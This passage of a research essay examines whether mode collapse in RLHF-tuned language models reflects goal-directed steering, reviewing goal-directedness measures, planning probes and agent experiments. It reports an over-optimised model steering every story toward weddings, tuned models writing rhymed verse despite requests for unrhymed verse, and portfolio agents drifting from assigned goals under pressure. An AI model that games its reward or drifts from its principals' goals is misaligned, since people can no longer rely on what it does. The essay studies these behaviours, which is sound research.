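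Commenters in other threads disagreed about whether RLHF inherently makes models plan ahead. Some argued that it must, because rewarding the whole answer trains the policy to choose each token for its effect on later ones. Others replied that a model trained with RLHF mostly predicts the next token of a high-scoring text, and that ordinary text prediction also copies people who write with consequences in mind. The two positions are compatible if the question is only whether a model looks ahead within an answer. They differ more on whether looking ahead in this way is evidence of goals that outlast the answer. A skeptic pointed out that training on single episodes does not directly reward such goals.

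The 97 case also exposes a weakness in xuan's formula. Someone could always add "say 97" to the list of possible goals, and the formula would then fit perfectly. A participant in a related thread pointed out that if an environment merely records what a system produces, we can describe any system as an agent whose goal is to produce exactly that. The description is never wrong, but it does not help anyone predict or summarise the behaviour.

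### A measure of goal-directedness

One way to avoid empty descriptions is to ask how much a proposed goal improves our predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate it, a researcher chooses a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of competence, the researcher then finds the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single decision, these policies have the form

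P(action) ∝ exp(ρ · expected U)

where ρ sets the competence. At ρ = 0, the policy acts at random, and as ρ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. This is the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with 1/β in place of ρ and a reference model that treats all actions equally. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the real behaviour than random guessing does:

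MEG = maximum over ρ of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. In a sequence of decisions, the measure adds up these terms.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average log-probability of its actions is −0.50 under the best-fitting policy and −0.69 under random guessing, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

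A mouse that always goes left has a policy with zero entropy, but it reaches the cheese only half the time, and no value of ρ predicts its choices better than guessing. Its MEG towards the cheese is therefore zero, lower than that of the less predictable mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. If the cheese had always been on the left, the same mouse would have scored 0.69. As with the grid, we cannot tell whether the mouse is pursuing an outcome or acting from habit if its situation never varies.

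The choice of outcome matters just as much. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions if the researcher allows every possible utility function. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For a single choice among n answers, the best-fitting utility function reproduces the model's own probabilities, so the score is log n minus the entropy of those probabilities. A model that always picks 97 from the numbers 0 to 100 scores log 101, or about 4.6 nats, and one that picks every number with equal probability scores zero. Goal-directedness measured this way is equivalent to low entropy, so every collapse would count as evidence of a goal.

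MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The more often they made the agent act at random, the closer its MEG came to zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG towards the true reward fell, even though the agents still acted optimally, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies can achieve it. Similarly, a reward that almost any polite answer would earn gives little evidence about what a polite model is pursuing.

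MEG is also limited in practice, because researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment and the calculation may require too much computing power for large problems. It describes behaviour only in the situations a policy encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from goals that merely happen to fit the behaviour. The disturbance test is one such intervention.

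### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections concern extreme cases. If the grid contains no cheese, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random is as good as any other strategy. MEG gives a score of zero when actions cannot affect the outcome, which seems reasonable, since the mouse's behaviour then gives no evidence about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse's choices count as affecting the outcome depends on how the researcher describes the situation.

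Their problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Researchers can replace the cheese with another food, but each test still leaves more than one possible description of the goal. The model that recommended Reims when the trains to Rouen stopped may have been aiming at a good day out, a city with a cathedral, or an answer the user would rate highly. Further disturbances could distinguish these three goals, but researchers can only test for goals they have thought of.

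Calculating the best move also quickly becomes unmanageable if two mice compete for the cheese, because each mouse's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A chatbot faces a similar difficulty because its users react to what it writes.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in such different ways that they share no common sign of it. Small networks that only sorted points into two classes are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for more specific information, using a language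 model agent's internal activations to decode its beliefs about the environment and its plans for the next several steps.

The critique is most damaging to the claim that a model simply is or isn't goal-directed. A narrower claim, such as that a model still sends travellers to Rouen when the trains stop, can be right or wrong whoever makes it, because the observer chooses which outcome and disturbance to test but not the result. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend realistic simulations to see whether behaviour persists under changing constraints.

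## Behavioural tests: do collapsed models steer toward outcomes?

The best-known report of a collapsed model that seems to steer toward an outcome is an anecdote from OpenAI. While Paul Christiano was there, researchers accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever story opening the GPT model received, its continuation eventually described a wedding party. The transition usually made sense within the story, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

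This resembles steering because stories with different openings reached the same ending, usually through text that fitted the opening. The section break is the most suggestive detail because it led to the same ending by a different means. But the evidence is very informal. Janus relayed Christiano's description without transcripts or counts, and the prompts all came from a fiction dataset, where a wedding is usually plausible.

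Christiano's own explanation is simpler. He thought the sentiment model was weak and probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a wedding would score highest however the story began. He contrasted this with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had optimised to address the user's request, so different prompts led to different stock endings.

Both readings can be true, because the reward explains why training selected weddings but not how the finished policy reaches one. A policy could reach a wedding without looking ahead. Suppose each new sentence has a 10% chance of introducing a wedding, and the story then stays on that subject. Within 30 sentences, 96% of stories will reach a wedding, whatever their opening. A policy that looks ahead might instead introduce an old sweetheart early because that makes a wedding easier to reach later.

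Researchers could tell these policies apart by using prompts that leave no natural way to reach a wedding, such as a story about the last survivor on an empty planet. A policy that only drifts towards wedding vocabulary would probably produce text that clashes with the setting, while one that steers towards weddings might use a flashback or a dream. The section break could be an example of steering, but one example can't show whether the policy changed stories more often when the plot left no natural way to a wedding.

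### Unrhymed verse that turns into rhyme

Chat models have shown a similar tendency to rhyme. According to Gwern Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse*, tuned models refuse to write unrhymed poetry and subtly steer unrhymed input towards rhyme. In 2023, Sawicki and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who did not use rhyme. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about 25% of the results departed from regular, rhymed verse.

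In forum comments, Branwen attributed this to the raters, who probably favoured rhymed verse because it is easier to judge than unrhymed verse. The policy then learned to stay within the rhymes it had memorised. Writing only simple quatrains also let it avoid the kinds of verse it was bad at. Training can reinforce such avoidance because it raises the score, even if the policy has no aim beyond finishing the poem.

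The policy kept writing rhymed quatrains despite a clear request for unrhymed verse. This is evidence against steering towards the user's approval, since a policy with that goal should have changed what it wrote. The remaining explanations are a habit of writing quatrains and steering towards rhyme itself. A researcher could distinguish them by supplying a line that ends in a word with no common rhyme, such as "month", and checking whether the policy arranges the following lines so that the stanza still rhymes.

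Branwen also suspected that tuned models plan their rhymes further ahead than base models do. Christiano guessed that tuned models look ahead about as much as base models do but give the result more weight. Both thought the question was worth testing, and later work on planning is relevant to it.

### Does a model need to be predictable in order to act?

The main argument that collapse serves a purpose comes from *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions. The RLHF models were worse at predicting text from nine collections, including chat data similar to their tuning data. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

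On text they had written themselves, however, the RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7 on their own text. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models, judging by how many tokens they treated as possible. The RLHF models' high confidence therefore depended on having written the preceding text themselves.

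Li and colleagues then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used a looser sampling setting for the RLHF models, so that short phrases were about as varied overall as in the base models' answers. Even so, the most common 10-gram, a run of ten consecutive words or word pieces, appeared on average in 60% of the RLHF answers to a prompt. The researchers aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least 20% of the answers. In answers to a question about Python and JavaScript, several long anchor spans recurred word for word and in the same order. Base models showed no such structure.

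Li and colleagues interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint for long answers. They argue that an agent can carry out a long plan only if it can predict its own later actions. For example, if an agent carries out each step of a ten-step plan as intended with a probability of 0.9, the whole plan succeeds 35% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, it succeeds 90% of the time. A base model has to keep its uncertainty because the next part of a document is uncertain, but a model that acts benefits from removing uncertainty about its own next steps. On this account, a model has to lose some variety to write coherent long answers.

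A predictable model need not be carrying out a plan, even if action requires predictability, and anchor spans can arise without a blueprint. Suppose raters reward answers that mention that JavaScript runs in web browsers, and don't care how an answer gets from one point to the next. The optimal policy under a KL penalty makes the rewarded sentence much more likely but leaves the connecting text about as varied as in the reference model. Its answers then consist of fixed passages separated by varied ones, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. SFT on answers written from a template would have the same effect. Li and colleagues matched the overall variety of phrases, but this does not rule out either explanation, because both concentrate the loss of variety in particular places.

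A better test would remove an anchor span halfway through an answer, prevent the model from writing those exact words again, and let it continue. The model should make the same point in other words or rearrange the points that depended on it if the span was part of a plan, and carry on without it if the span was only a likely phrase. The base model would have to continue the same edited text for comparison, because good text prediction also fills obvious gaps. Janus's edits to the answers about bugs were an informal version of this test, but the ending that returned did not depend on the sentences before it.

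### Tests of planning ahead

Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict later tokens from a model's hidden state, up to three tokens beyond the next one. It worked better on the RLHF model than on the base model when each was predicting its own text. They acknowledge that the RLHF model's text is easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why such results cannot establish planning. A classifier can easily predict the future tokens of a model that is only counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although the task requires no plan.

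Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When they switched off the internal features that represented the planned word, models that had chosen "an" correctly became less likely to do so. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely where models had failed.

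This is planning one or two words ahead. Rhyming couplets allow a longer test. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit: "His hunger was a powerful habit".

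Maar and colleagues extended this to 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. The second line then tended to end with the new rhyme, and its earlier words changed too. One model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

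To check that the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. The experiment reverses the disturbance test, because the researchers changed the intended rhyme and found that the earlier words changed with it.

Planning scores were generally higher for instruction-tuned models than for their base models, which gives Branwen's suspicion some support. But the tuned models also rhymed better, and the scores rose with rhyming ability, so the result is also compatible with Christiano's guess. Base models with as few as 1 billion parameters showed some planning, so it does not originate in post-training. Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models, which often settled on a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of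 the line around it. The two studies used different criteria for a planned ending, which may explain part of the disagreement.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to showing what tuning changes. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. The base model succeeded 54% of the time on 13 problems that the tuned model solved by planning, and every time on 11 that the tuned model solved without planning. The tuned model scored 100% on both sets only because the researchers had chosen problems it could solve.

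In many of its mistakes, the base model did plan, but it could also pursue a competing plan. For a problem about tetrahedral numbers, both versions planned towards a formula with a "2" at a certain point, but the base model also planned towards one with a minus sign there, which gave the wrong answer. Tuning seems to have removed the competing plan rather than created the ability to plan. This loss of variety helps the model reach a correct answer, much as Christiano's guess would predict, and it is harmless because the discarded plan was wrong.

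None of these experiments relates a model's planning score to the variety of its answers. Researchers could do this by running Maar and colleagues' test on every released checkpoint of one model and measuring variety at the same checkpoints. Comparing unrelated models would be less reliable because a model's size and architecture affect whether planning information forms at an identifiable site in the network, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports.

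### Steering in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a longer task than planning a rhyme for the end of one line. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a map, one move at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 maps, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open space to mazes.

On the smallest maps, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. The figure was 100% in open space and 67% in mazes. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the maps, and swapped the start with the goal, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A policy that had only learned to move left, like the one in the three-by-three grid, would have failed many of these tests.

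An agent can evidently respond flexibly to obstacles and still act on an association that doesn't help it. When a locked door blocked the way, this agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, it reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% without the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

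To test whether the model's mistakes came from a lack of goal-directedness or from an inaccurate picture of the map, the researchers trained classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The reconstructions got about 70 to 75% of squares right. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real map, 58% on average were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some failures may therefore have been sensible moves given the model's inaccurate picture of the map.

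The researchers could also decode some of the agent's plan. They predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded after it had reasoned, compared with 25% by guessing. From activations recorded before it reasoned, they predicted its first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. This is not yet evidence of planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard. Replacing activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers replaced them in all layers at once, so they could not establish that the decoded maps and plans caused its behaviour.

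This study did measure variety, as the entropy of the agent's moves over repeated runs. Entropy was higher on the harder maps, where the agent also did worse. An easy map can produce both low entropy and good performance, because there may be only one sensible move and the agent finds it, so this pattern may not reflect a link between low entropy and steering. The study tested one finished model, with no base model for comparison, so it cannot show whether post-training changed either variety or steering.

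It does illustrate a problem with using token probabilities to look for collapse. After reasoning, the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, even on maps where its choice varied between runs. The uncertainty was in the reasoning, so the researchers had to measure it by counting moves over many runs.

### Keeping to a goal under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic managed a simulated share portfolio. In the main experiment, the assigned goal was to minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions, but the instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions.

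One drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent invested in low-emission shares than it did in a run with no competing goal. The other, for inaction, measures its failure to sell the high-emission shares it had bought for profit. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over 20 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. But in the hardest setting, which added emails and news reports urging it to keep pursuing profit, it failed to sell many of the high-emission shares and scored 0.72 for inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, without any such pressure.

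To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be continuing whatever pattern they found in their past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations between models were not statistically significant.

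Consistent behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has a goal. In a version with no temporary phase, agents with strongly worded instructions drifted little when messages urged them to change course, but an agent can pass that test by repeating its earlier purchases. Most of the agents did worse when they had to return to the original goal after a long profit phase. This required them to break a pattern, so self-repetition worked against outcome-directed behaviour.

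However, repetition within one conversation differs from mode collapse. The drift scores are averages over runs, so they do not measure how varied the agents' choices were. An agent that bought the same low-emission share every time could get the same score as one that chose among twenty. The four models also differ in many ways besides how varied their outputs are, so their ranking cannot establish a link between collapse and goals.

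### The missing experiment

To establish a link between collapse and steering toward outcomes, researchers would have to vary a model's entropy and the behaviour rewarded in training independently, then measure both output variety and steering in every resulting model.

A software repair task would be suitable. It could have four standard repair procedures, one of which cannot work in some tasks because a tool is broken. All the models start from the same checkpoint and train on the same tasks. Half of them get a reward when the program passes its tests, however it was repaired. The others get it for following any one of the four procedures exactly, whether or not the repair works. Within each half, some models train normally and lose entropy, while others receive an entropy bonus that keeps it near its starting level, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

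The table shows what two rival hypotheses predict when a tool breaks in a way the models did not meet in training.

| Reward for | Entropy | If low entropy produces steering | If outcome rewards produce steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | Low | Changes procedure | Changes procedure |
| Passing the tests | High | Little response | Changes procedure |
| Following a procedure | Low | Changes procedure | Little response |
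| Following a procedure | High | Little response | Little response |

The two middle rows distinguish the hypotheses. Jin and colleagues' entropy bonus and the random-reward experiments suggest that researchers could produce such models.

The test should measure how much a model's choice of procedure changes once it has had a chance to discover the fault. Counting successful repairs would be misleading, because a model that picks one of the four procedures at random avoids the broken one 75% of the time without reacting to the fault, while a model that always uses the broken one fails every time. After the chance to discover the fault, the random model still uses the broken procedure in 25% of runs, whereas a model that steers should nearly stop using it. Each model would also need a separate test of whether it can carry out all four procedures when told to, so that inability is not mistaken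 for a failure to steer. Variety should be measured on tasks where every tool works, by counting different procedures as well as different wordings.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers the nearest existing comparison, using a task in which a model must choose the next node on the way to a target. Models trained with either of two RL methods planned better than SFT models, which had learned misleading associations between nodes that often occur together. Diversity fell during training with policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, and fell less with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. Better planning therefore did not require the full collapse that policy gradient produced. But the two RL methods differ in more than their effect on diversity, and the task measured accuracy at reaching targets,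 not recovery from unexpected obstacles.

The experiment could also test Li and colleagues' argument that an agent needs to predict itself to carry out long plans. If they are right, the high-entropy models rewarded for passing tests should do nearly as well as the low-entropy ones on short repairs but fall behind as the number of steps grows. Researchers would have to sample both groups at a low temperature as well as the usual one. If the gap disappeared at the low temperature, that would mean the high-entropy models could steer just as well and random sampling had been disrupting their plans.
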